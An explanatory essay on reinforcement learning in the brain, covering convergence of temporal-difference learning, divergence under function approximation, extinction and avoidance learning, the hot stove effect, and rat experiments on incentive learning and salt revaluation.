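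The same thing happens in larger worlds. If an animal corrects a situation's value fully (α = 1), the new error is γ times the average error of the situations that can follow. The reward cancels because it is in both the learned target and the true value. An average can't be larger than the largest error in it, so one round of corrections to every situation shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its old size. After 22 rounds with γ at 0.9, it is less than a tenth of its original size. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves this for a closely related rule. Smaller learning rates slow the correction but also average out chance variation in what follows.

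Reward therefore determines where the values end up, while discounting and experience determine whether they get there. The full guarantee needs several conditions.

The animal must have a separate value for each situation, and the average reward in each situation and the chances of what comes next must stay the same. A fixed innate rule is not quite enough to keep the average reward constant, because primary reward also depends on the state of the body. Thirst, for example, would have to count as part of the situation, with separate values for the well when the animal is thirsty and when it is not.

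The animal must also keep returning to every situation indefinitely. If it never tests a value again, any error in that value remains, which is a serious problem for anything it has learned to avoid.

Whether a learned value settles on the true average reward also depends on the learning rate, α. Suppose juice worth 1 comes at random on half of an animal's visits. If α is fixed at 0.1, the value keeps fluctuating around 0.5, typically by about 0.11, because each new outcome moves it. For the value to settle at exactly 0.5, α has to shrink, but not too quickly. The learning rates over all visits must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. If α instead started at 0.1 and fell by 10 percent at every visit, about 36 percent of the original error would never be corrected.

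A shrinking learning rate works poorly in a changing world. With a rate of 1/n, the value is the plain average of all past outcomes, so if juice stops after 1,000 rewarded visits, the value takes another 1,000 visits to fall by half. An animal has to give up some precision to notice change, and the mathematical guarantee of exact convergence applies only in a world that doesn't change.

### Correct for the current policy

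Even when all these conditions hold, the values are correct only for the animal's current policy, or way of choosing actions. Suppose a left turn at a fork leads to orange juice and a right turn to apple juice, and a monkey learns a separate value for each juice. If it turns left nine times in ten, the fork is worth 0.9 for orange juice and 0.1 for apple juice (with γ at 1). When the monkey begins to want apple juice and turns right nine times in ten, the fork's value for orange juice falls to 0.1, although orange juice is as good and as close as before.

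Mahajan and Seymour simulated a learner of this kind while switching which of two juices mattered more. As it pursued one juice, it unlearned the value of the other, so it adapted poorly when the priorities switched back. The reward signal can't prevent this unlearning, because the lower value is correct for a learner that keeps turning away from that juice.

A learner can avoid the problem by estimating values for a policy other than the one it is following, a method called off-policy learning. Mahajan and Seymour's preferred learner does this, and its values stayed stable in the same simulation. Off-policy learning can be safe when the learner stores a separate value for each situation, but the striatum probably doesn't store values that way.

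### When situations share connections

If the striatum computes V = w·φ, changing the weight of one connection changes the value of every situation that activates that connection. Animals face far more situations than they could store separately, so some situations must share connections, and this sharing weakens the guarantee.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning still settles on a single set of values for a fixed policy if V is a weighted sum of this kind and the animal updates its values along the path it actually follows. Those values need not be the true ones, or even the best that the connections could represent. A shorter account of the work, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives a limit on how far off they can be:

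error of the learned values ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best available values

λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how long the tag on recently active connections lasts. At λ = 0, each error corrects only the situation the animal has just left, and with γ at 0.9, the final error can be up to ten times the smallest possible error. This limit falls to 1.9 times when λ is 0.9, and to 1 times when λ is 1. Longer-lasting tags lower the limit, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that shorter ones led to faster learning in many experiments.

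If some setting of the connections would give the true values, TD learning finds those values. Otherwise, some error in the learned values is permanent. This may have happened in the monkeys that could not learn to alternate their responses across a delay after orbitofrontal damage.

The formula also weights each situation by how often the animal visits it. An error of 10 in a situation that makes up 1 percent of visits counts as much as an error of 1 everywhere. The overall error can therefore be low even when the learned value of a rare, possibly dangerous event is very wrong.

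### How a value can grow without reward

Sharing can also make a value grow without limit. *Intro to Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, 2020) gives a small example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fits the two places above. Suppose a single connection of strength w now supplies both values, and its input is twice as active at B as at A. Then V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. There is still no reward, so the correct w is 0.

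If the learner updates only A, the error is:

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

With α at 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it passes 10 after 30 updates and keeps growing. Raising V(A) toward V(B) also raises V(B), and whenever γ is above 0.5, the target rises faster than the estimate, so the gap between them widens.

A rat that walked from A to B and then to the end of the trial would not have this problem. The update at A would still increase w by the same proportion, but the update at B would then multiply w by 0.6. Each complete trial would therefore reduce w by about 35 percent.

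The divergence comes from combining approximation (situations share connections), bootstrapping (values train other values) and off-policy learning (the learner updates values along a different path from the one it is evaluating). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the learner aims at the right targets, separate values stay stable however often each situation is visited, but shared values do not. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any pattern of visits other than the natural one, the values diverge on some task with some set of inputs.

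*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a larger example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, in which five outer situations all lead to a central one and the learner samples all six equally often. The learner's connection strengths grow without bound. The survey contrasts this with Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, TD-Gammon, which used approximation and bootstrapping but learned from games it played with the same policy it was evaluating.

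Two parts of the triad are not always safe together, although the survey and the lecture *Off-policy methods with approximation* both say that any two are. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a case in which TD learning diverged without off-policy updates, because the value was a nonlinear function of the connections. They called their example somewhat contrived, and TD-Gammon used a nonlinear network without trouble. But neurons are nonlinear too, so no proof guarantees that learning in the brain converges, even when an animal learns only from the path it is on.

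Nobody has shown that values in the brain diverge like this. Neurons can't fire infinitely fast, so a runaway value would eventually have to stop growing, though it could be badly wrong by then. The danger would be greatest if animals learned from remembered or imagined steps, because they might rehearse the approach to B much more often than its disappointing end.

Some remedies for divergence would suit a brain. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that divergence is less of a risk if the learner waits for enough steps before relying on an estimate. In the example, looking two steps ahead from A takes the learner past B to the end of the trial, so the target for A is 0 and w shrinks. Baird proposed a rule that always converges, but it can settle on different values from those TD learning aims at.

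### When innate circuits accept a learned guess

These results all assume that reward arrives as a separate, reliable signal. Steven Byrnes doubts that the brain's innate circuits supply one at every moment.

Each learned predictor in his theory learns to output what a teaching signal will be a fraction of a second later. The innate circuits send that signal in one of two modes. In override mode, they set its value themselves, as when a burn hurts or a warm sweater feels good, and the predictor learns to anticipate that value. In defer mode, they receive no independent evidence about how things are going, so they send the predictor's own output back as the teaching signal. Someone who feels cold and walks upstairs for a sweater spends half a minute in defer mode, with only a learned guess that the trip is worthwhile.

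If the situation changes during defer mode, the new guess corrects the old one, much as in TD learning. If the situation stays the same, the guess matches the teaching signal, so there is no error to correct. In the ordinary TD formula, an unchanged situation means V(next) = V(now), so without reward the error is (γ − 1)V(now). The value would slowly decay with γ at 0.99, but would last indefinitely with no discounting, as in Byrnes's simplified version.

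Byrnes illustrates this with the psychiatrist David Burns's story about his own fear of heights. In high school, Burns wanted to join the stage crew of a play, which meant climbing ladders to adjust the lights. His drama teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about 15 minutes. Then the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterward he loved climbing ladders.

On Byrnes's reading, the predictors of fear kept receiving the same input on the ladder and giving the same output, which the innate circuits accepted. Eventually, because nothing was happening, an innate circuit overrode the predictors and calmed the body. The mismatch between this override and the predicted fear produced an error that changed the predictors. Byrnes imagines a similar time limit in digestion, where innate circuits shut down enzyme production if a predictor keeps triggering it and no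 food arrives.

The story fits the model, but it is Burns's memory of one afternoon, and he could have learned that standing on a ladder did not lead to a fall. The best reason to think the change came from an override rather than gradual learning is that it was sudden. Byrnes says he has only worked through the algorithm in his head, not simulated it. But if he is right, a fixed innate rule corrects a steady prediction only when something triggers an override, and a long period without harm may not be enough by itself.

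The model also changes what counts as a correct value. Byrnes thinks the brain's values come closer to predicting the next override than to adding up all future reward. He points out that he doesn't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. A learner could therefore predict the next override accurately and still misestimate total reward.

Even an override can depend on learning. Byrnes gives the example of a person alone in bed who remembers something funny and laughs. Laughter is pleasant, so innate circuits issue a positive signal, but a memory triggered that signal. In his account, the innate circuits respond to a mixture of bodily arousal and calm, and learned predictors can produce both. Learned input can also make an override more accurate. This may happen when rats that lack salt approach a cue for salt that they used to avoid.

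The convergence proofs assume that each situation has a stable average reward. That assumption can fail if learned predictions help trigger primary reward, because the reward for the same event can then change as the predictions change, even though the innate rule stays the same. The learned values might still settle, but the proofs don't guarantee it.

### Responses that come back after extinction

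Extinction tests whether the absence of an outcome corrects a learned value. After an animal learns that a cue predicts food or a shock, the experimenter presents the cue alone, and the animal gradually stops responding. If the animal stores one value for each situation, its expectation should then stay low until the outcome follows the cue again.

Often it doesn't. The psychologist Mark Bouton, who has studied extinction since the late 1970s, emphasizes three ways in which the response can return:

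- After enough time, the cue brings back some of the response without any further training. Ivan Pavlov saw this in his dogs and called it spontaneous recovery.
- In renewal, a rat learns to fear a tone in one box and loses the fear in a different box. When it hears the tone in the first box again, it is afraid again.
- In reinstatement, the rat receives a few shocks without the tone after extinction. The tone then frightens it again, mainly if the shocks came in the box where the experimenters test it.

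None of these procedures pairs the tone with a shock again, so the old learning must have survived extinction in some form. Extinction evidently suppressed much of it. But the response usually returns only in part, so extinction may also weaken the original learning.

One explanation of renewal is that the tone and the box share the correction during extinction. Suppose the tone's connection to the shock prediction starts at a strength of 1 and the second box's connection starts at 0. The tone and the box are present together during extinction, so each error lowers both connections equally. Learning stops when their sum reaches 0, with the tone at 0.5 and the box at −0.5. The rat is then calm in that box, but anywhere else the tone still predicts shock at half its original strength. The learning rule has worked as it should, removing the error only for the combination of tone and box that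 the rat experienced.

Bouton doubts that this is the main explanation, because the box where extinction took place often shows no sign of having become a safety signal. He argues that the tone acquires a second meaning, "no shock", and that the surroundings help determine which meaning the animal retrieves. The second meaning depends more than the first on the place where the animal learned it. Other researchers propose that when the shocks stop, the animal infers that it has entered a new situation and starts learning a new value for it, leaving the old value unchanged.

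Renewal is consistent with the convergence guarantee because the rat has had no evidence that the tone is harmless in the first box. A table with separate entries for the two boxes would produce the same result. Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain because the tone and the box are the same as at the end of extinction. Bouton proposes that the passage of time also changes the context. If so, a rat needs correction across many times and places, not just many trials in one session. In some experiments, extinguishing a fear in several places made it less likely to return, but in others it made no difference.

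## Why avoided outcomes keep their wrong values

In Bouton's extinction procedures, the experimenter makes sure that the animal meets the cue without the shock. An animal that is free to leave may never stay long enough to find out that the shock has stopped. The argument that its fear can then last indefinitely has four steps:

1. Innate circuits issue primary reward only for what actually happens to the animal.
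2. What happens to the animal depends partly on what it does.
3. What it does depends on the values it has already learned.
4. A value low enough to stop the animal from choosing an option therefore also prevents the reward that would correct that value.

Values that are too high tend to get corrected, because a bird that overrates a bitter berry eats it and lowers its value. If the bird underrates a sweet berry, the value stays too low only when the error is large enough to make the bird pass the berry up. If the berry is worth 5 and the bird values it at 3, the bird will still eat it when everything else on offer is worth 2, and the value will rise.

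### How a learner abandons the better option

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives +3 or −1 with equal probability. The risky option is better because its average reward is +1. A learner starts with a learned value of 0 for both, tries the risky option first and stops choosing it once its learned value falls below 0. With a learning rate α of 0.5, each new value is halfway between the old value and the latest reward.

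Half of all such learners get −1 on the first draw. Their value for the risky option falls to −0.5, and they never try it again. The others get +3, which raises the value to 1.5. One bad draw then lowers it to 0.25, and a second lowers it to −0.375. A long lucky streak doesn't help much, because the value stays below 3, so one bad draw brings it below 1 and a second in a row brings it below 0.

| Draws from the risky option | Learners who would still choose it |
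|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 1.0% |

Learners who drop the option still value it between −0.5 and 0, although it is worth +1. If the risky option gave +1 or −3 instead, the same learners would correctly drop it too.

A shrinking learning rate helps some learners. If the rate is 1/n on the nth draw, two bad draws after many good ones change the learned value only a little. About 46 percent of learners then never drop the option, while the other 54 percent still do, nearly all on the first draw.

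Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. They propose that risk aversion and resistance to change, which people often attribute to a person's character or an organization's culture, can both result from repeating what has worked. The learner in the example ends up choosing as if it disliked risk, though it has no dislike of risk as such.

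Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that sample an option less when they think it is worse, even if they never give it up completely. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it three more times if the first draw is good, but only once more if it is bad. On average, the learner's estimate will be 0.25 after a good first draw and −0.5 after a bad one. Across many learners, the average estimate is −0.125, because bad first draws are averaged with fewer later draws.

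### False beliefs about beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested whether people make this mistake. Students played a computer game in which they chose whether to eat beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one removed 10. A player who refused a bean learned nothing about it. After three rounds with the same 36 beans, the 88 players classified beans as good or bad without feedback. They were right about 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones.

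Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 208 players, to test whether people learn bad beans better because losses hold their attention more than gains. Some players also saw what each refused bean would have done, and they learned good and bad beans equally well. The others, who saw only the results of their own choices, again did better on the bad beans. Greater attention to losses is a poor explanation, because it should have made both groups do better on the bad beans.

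Two more experiments changed how willing people were to try the beans. In one, some players first solved mazes in which an animal reached food, and their game instructions stressed gaining points. The others solved mazes in which the animal escaped a predator, and their instructions stressed not losing points. The first group accepted 69 percent of beans and the second 56 percent. In the other experiment, players accepted 73 percent of beans when good ones were worth +10 and bad ones −2, and 63 percent when good ones were worth +2 and bad ones −10. In both experiments, the group that tried more beans had a smaller gap between its knowledge of good and bad ones.

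In the last experiment, 75 players began by reading handwritten notes, supposedly from successful earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. When the beans were bad but the notes called them good, players tried them, lost energy and, by the fourth encounter, avoided them as much as players who had read a true warning. When the beans were good but the notes called them bad, most players avoided them throughout the game, and this group did much worse than any other at the final test.

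Among players for whom these beans really were good, accuracy at the test correlated at 0.89 with how often they had eaten them. The notes still had some effect after the researchers controlled for how often players ate the beans, so some players may have trusted the advice regardless of what they did in the game. The advice also had to be convincing, since in an earlier experiment with a milder note, only the players who initially followed it, roughly half, showed the same pattern.

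### Dogs that kept jumping

The false warning about the beans survived 15 encounters, but avoidance of a shock can last much longer. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported in 1953 that dogs trained to jump a barrier at a warning signal kept jumping without any further shocks, and the review *Avoidance learning* says they continued long after the shock device was turned off. *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior* (Wyrwicka, 1980) reports that the strength of the shock matters. After weak shocks and a long warning, animals stopped avoiding after several signals without shock. When a strong shock had come within seconds of the signal, avoidance lasted for months of testing.

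Temporal-difference (TD) learning can explain the jumping if the dog stores a separate value for each action. Suppose the shock has a value of −10 and the effort of jumping −0.1. Turning off the shock raises the true value of staying to 0, but the dog never stays, so the stored value of staying remains at −10. The dog does hear the signal on every trial, however, and as long as it jumps in time, nothing worse than the effort of jumping follows, so the signal's value rises toward −0.1. The dog could therefore lose most of its fear of the signal and still jump every time.

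Solomon and Wynne thought instead that a quick jump ends the signal before fear has time to develop, which protects the fear from extinction. Wyrwicka argues that the relief after each jump rewards the dog for jumping. In support, she cites a study by Fonberg in which dogs stopped jumping within 46 trials when the signal continued after they jumped. But those dogs also heard long signals without a shock afterward, so they had new evidence about the danger as well as less relief.

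A lack of evidence doesn't explain every case of persistent avoidance. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain that avoids shocks almost perfectly. These rats avoided less by the end of an extinction session, then avoided again on the first trial of the next one. They had already experienced the warning signal without the shock, so their return to avoidance looks more like spontaneous recovery than a lack of evidence.

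Avoidance can also fade even when the animal is free to keep avoiding. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that kept avoiding through many trials without shock, but after 270 trials were waiting past the time when the shock used to come. One possible reason is that their timing varied, so when they left a little later than usual, they learned that a little more of the wait was safe.

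### What would make the animal test the value again

Random exploration makes the animal sometimes choose an option that it thinks is worse. Suppose the learner with the risky option picks the lower-valued option on a random tenth of trials. After it drops the risky option, it takes 20 trials on average to draw a +3, which always lifts the option's value above 0. No learner avoids the option forever, but two bad draws in a row will make it drop the option again. In the long run, with α still at 0.5, it chooses the better option on only 30 percent of trials. If it averages all its draws instead, the risky option's value settles at +1 as long as the payments don't change.

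Random exploration works poorly when a test requires many unusual choices in a row. If an animal makes each such choice one time in ten, it will make ten in a row about once in ten billion attempts. Similarly, a dog that hesitates for a second before jumping has not tested whether it is safe to wait the whole time.

**A novelty bonus** adds value to options the animal has rarely tried. It can offset a low starting value or one unlucky result. If the bonus is 1 divided by the number of draws, a learner that gets −1 on its first draw values the risky option at −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and tries it again. Only a quarter of learners, instead of half, drop the option within two draws. But the bonus fades as the option becomes familiar, so it would do little for a dog that knows the shock box well after hundreds of trials. A bonus that grew with the time since the last test would keep sending the animal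 back to options that really are bad.

**Forced exposure** can work when fear is too strong for either of these. Wyrwicka describes a 1966 study by Baum, who kept animals on a grid floor that had once delivered shocks. After a few minutes without shock, they soon stopped avoiding it. A later researcher found that the method didn't always work by itself. When Solomon and colleagues blocked the dogs' escape with a glass barrier, the dogs stopped trying to jump, but only while the barrier was there. As in renewal, the correction held only in the situation where the animal had received it.

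Avoidance doesn't necessarily impair learning from later exposure. In the three experiments of *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid a shock lost their fear of the warning tone about as well as paired rats that could not avoid it. But long practice at avoidance may make exposure less effective. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats after 8 or 20 days of avoidance training. Experimenters then blocked the safe platform for four days and played the tone without shock. At the end, the rats with more training still froze more.

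**Information about options not taken** lets an animal or person learn about an option without choosing it. In the second bean experiment, this information eliminated the difference between good and bad beans. An animal can sometimes infer such information, as when a mouse finds water at one port and concludes that the other is now worse. Innate circuits may also revalue some outcomes before the animal has experienced them in its current state. But inferences and advice can be wrong. Players who read false warnings about beans they hadn't tried were kept from discovering the truth. Even players who received full feedback still tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad.

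### When one trial is too many

Testing a low value is a bad idea if the test could kill the animal. Suppose a forager tries an unfamiliar mushroom on one trial in a hundred, and one in ten of these tests is fatal. It has about a 63 percent chance of dying within 1,000 trials. A novelty bonus increases the risk because it is largest for the mushrooms the forager knows least about. Forced exposure is safe only if whoever imposes it already knows the danger has passed.

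Overestimates are also hard to correct when the outcome is irreversible. A forager that overrates a deadly mushroom will eat it and die before it can use the lower value. Irreversible outcomes that aren't fatal can raise the same problem. Someone who tries a drug that changes what they want can't go back and judge the result by their earlier values.

Evolution can correct some of these mistakes across generations, because animals that lack a useful fear leave fewer descendants. A mouse flees from an expanding dark shape even if a bird has never attacked it. If a danger is too new to have shaped the innate rule, an animal has to rely on milder warning signs, its knowledge of similar things or what happens to others. If these lead it to avoid something harmless, it won't discover the mistake from its own experience.

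## Valuing an outcome before the first experience of it

A rat that has eaten a food only when hungry has no record of what that food is worth when it is thirsty. This can make the values it infers from the food wrong. In the formula V(light) = p(food | light) × V(food), p(food | light) can be right while V(food) comes from a bodily state the rat is no longer in. Innate circuits can correct V(food) once the rat eats, but by then it has already decided to go for the food. Results from two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether the correction can come earlier.

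### Rats that had to drink first

In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar water and food pellets, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and counted their lever presses while giving no rewards. Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, so rats that had pressed the lever for sugar water should have pressed more. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that these rats pressed more only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Otherwise, it made no difference which reward the lever had brought.

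This is incentive learning, in which an animal finds out what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. Rats often need the same step after an illness, when they have to taste a food again before they stop working for it.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether rats also need this step when they become less thirsty. For six days, 32 rats alternated between a day of thirst and a day of free access to water. Half drank a flavored carbohydrate solution on the thirsty days, and half drank it on the other days. While thirsty, all the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution. Half of each group could then drink as much water as they liked before a 30-minute test, during which the rats received no solution.

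| State when the rat first drank the solution | State at the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group pressed significantly less than the others. The third group wasn't thirsty either, but it had never drunk the solution without being thirsty, and it pressed as though nothing had changed. It pressed more than the thirsty rats did, but with eight rats in each group, that difference could easily be chance. When the experimenters made the solution available again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training rate, than the thirsty ones. The solution was therefore worth less to them, and they learned this by drinking it.

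In a further experiment, 36 rats learned two actions, each earning a different solution. Each rat had earlier drunk one of the solutions when it was not thirsty. In a test without thirst, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned that solution. So they knew which action led to which solution, but they needed the earlier drinking to learn that solution's value when they were not thirsty.

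### A repulsive cue that became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found the opposite with salt. They trained 12 rats in a chamber with three levers that came out of the walls. One lever, with its own sound, was followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, delivered into the mouth through an implanted tube. The rats gaped in disgust. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

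One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium loss, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more interested in levers in general.

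The rats first tasted the salty water in their new state after this test, and they then showed mostly signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips and paws. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever again partly repelled the rats, although they had not tasted such strong salt since the day of the test.

A cached value can't explain the first approach, because every pairing had lowered the lever's value. A value inferred from the remembered taste of salt can't explain it either, because every memory of that taste was bad. The rats needed a value for salt when they were short of sodium, and they had no experience from which to learn one.

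It is hard to rule out that the rats had some earlier experience of eating salt when they needed it. Steven Byrnes notes that they may have run slightly short of sodium at times while growing up, and that their ordinary food may have tasted a little salty, so they could have generalized from those occasions. He thinks this is less likely than an innate response, and it would be a large step from faintly salty food to a taste that had always disgusted them. Robinson and Berridge also accept that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to find a metal lever attractive.

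Earlier experiments had supported the same conclusion. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe rats that had tasted a bitter or sour flavor mixed with salt. When the rats first became short of sodium, they sought out that flavor even without the salt. The lever experiment was a much harder test because its cue had to change from strongly repulsive to attractive.

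### Levers, flaps and chains

The salt and sugar-water experiments differ in at least three ways. The outcomes were different, the rats in the salt experiment approached a cue instead of performing an action that earned something, and the salt followed its cue directly. A 1992 study by Bernard Balleine removes the first difference, because he measured two responses for the same food.

Balleine's rats pressed a lever for food pellets and then pushed open a flap to reach them. Some rats trained while hungry and had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach. When Balleine tested these rats after they had eaten freely, they pressed the lever as often as hungry rats but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Lever pressing therefore depended on incentive learning, while flap opening changed with the rat's current hunger even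 without such learning.

Even if the flap smelled of food, that can't be the whole explanation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1995 experiment without a flap, in which rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After filling up on their usual food, the rats did less of the second action but no less of the first. If they had also tasted the pellets while full, they did less of the first action too.

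In their own experiments, Balleine and colleagues devalued the reward with illness instead of fullness. Sixteen thirsty rats performed the two actions for sugar water in a single session. Half received a nausea-inducing injection immediately afterward, and half received it six hours later, too late to link it to the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the rats injected later, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection, and some then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

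| Outcome | What changed | Response | Did the response change before the rat tasted the outcome again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very salty water | Loss of sodium | Approaching the lever that signaled it | Yes |
| Sugar water or pellets | Hunger to thirst | Pressing a lever | No |
| Pellets | Hunger to fullness | Pressing a lever before opening a flap | No |
| Pellets | Hunger to fullness | Opening the flap | Yes |
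| Pellets | Hunger to fullness | First of two actions | No |
| Pellets | Hunger to fullness | Second of two actions | Yes |
| Sugar water | Illness | First of two actions | No |
| Sugar water | Illness | Second of two actions | Yes |

Only the responses close to the outcome changed at once. Yet close and distant responses can be separated by very little time. In the 2005 experiment, the rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first. In the 1995 study, removing the flap made lever pressing respond directly to changes in bodily need, although it can't have saved the rats much time. The number of steps left before the outcome may therefore matter more than the time left.

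The flap may also explain a disagreement between laboratories. Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back on an action after illness had devalued the food it earned, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues note that his rats didn't have to open a flap.

### A different route for cues and actions

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt result by adding the state of the body to the calculation of value. In the notation used above, a simple version is:

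V(lever, body) = p(salt | lever) × r(salt, body)

The rats had learned the first term, that the lever predicts salt. The second term is the value of salt to the body in its present state. If the brain can supply that value without a memory of it, the lever's value can change from negative to positive before the rat tastes anything. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based because the cue has to predict which outcome is coming, not just whether it is good or bad.

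The sugar lever and the third lever show why the outcome's identity matters. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a factor κ (kappa) represents the body's current state and adjusts a cue's learned value, in one version by adding the logarithm of κ. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the value stays at −2. If sodium loss raises κ to 20, the value becomes −2 + 3 = +1. But if the brain made the same adjustment for every cue, the value of the third lever, which predicted nothing, would rise from 0 to 3, and the rats would have rushed to it as well. The brain must adjust only the cues for salt, which it could not do if it stored a number for each cue without any record of the outcome. Dayan and Berridge say that the κ model describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it, and that nobody had yet proposed a full algorithm.

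On their account, actions may work differently because the brain evaluates them by the remembered value of their outcomes. Dickinson and Balleine had proposed a similar division in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994). In their theory, a cue's effect on motivation depends on the animal's current needs, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state of need. The value that guides an action, however, changes only after the animal has consumed the outcome in that state.

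Another possibility is that the brain can calculate an action's new value but doesn't rely on it. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that an unfamiliar bodily state makes an inferred value uncertain, so an older cached value controls behavior until the animal tastes the outcome. Cues and actions would then draw on the same knowledge. This explanation is harder to apply to rats that had pressed a lever for sugar water in only one session before becoming ill. Those rats also had to taste the sugar water again before they pressed less, and one session is little time to build a reliable cached value.

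Some evidence suggests where in the brain the salt lever gets its new value. Robinson and Berridge examined 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The combination of the salt lever and sodium loss sharply raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons. Fos also rose in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), but not significantly. The OFC is unlikely to be essential for this revaluation, because in a 1982 study cited by Dayan and Berridge, rats without a neocortex could still revalue what they had learned about salt when they became short of it. By contrast, the response to a cue that never came before food disappears when experimenters inactivate the OFC.

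### An innate response to an imminent outcome

Byrnes explains the same results by the time horizon of the learned predictors that provide input to the innate circuits. One large predictor estimates how good or bad a situation or plan is overall. Many smaller ones predict specific bodily events, such as the taste of salt or the start of nausea.

Byrnes thinks the learned prediction in the salt experiment was the same before and after the injections: salt was about to arrive. On his account, an innate rule turned that prediction into a negative signal when the rat had enough sodium and a positive one when it didn't. In his terms, the innate circuits overrode the learned estimate of value instead of deferring to it.

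When a rat is at a lever, a few steps from the food, its prediction of overall value is strong, but its specific predictions are too weak for the innate circuits to apply their rule. The rat therefore acts on a value it learned in another state. When it reaches the flap, the specific prediction becomes strong enough for the innate circuits to respond. If the rat has already eaten the food in its current state, the overall predictor has learned to take that state into account and can guide the rat from the lever onward.

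Dickinson described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the melon in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, watermelon still attracted him from a distance because the overall predictor had not yet learned about the sickness, and the prediction of nausea was too weak to stop him until he was near the fruit.

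Byrnes said in January 2026 that he had oversimplified. After that morning, just thinking about watermelon from far away could presumably have turned Dickinson's stomach, so some specific predictions can be made from further away than the story suggests, at least in people. The salt lever also appeared eight seconds before the salt, which is longer than the usual gap between the two actions in the 2005 experiment. Byrnes answers that the rats learned what the lever meant in the last moment before the salt, while the lever was still in view, and applied this to its first appearance. That could be right, but the story then depends heavily on what counts as near.

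Another experiment supports his view that the specific prediction doesn't reach back to an earlier action. In 1983, Dickinson and a colleague gave rats both salt water and plain water. Some rats had to press a lever for the salt water while the plain water came freely, and others had the reverse. When the experimenters made the rats short of sodium for the first time, the rats pressed more, but both groups pressed equally, even though pressing had never produced salt for one of them. The cage where they had tasted salt probably excited them in general, and the lever was an obvious thing to press, so the increase doesn't contradict the results with sugar water.

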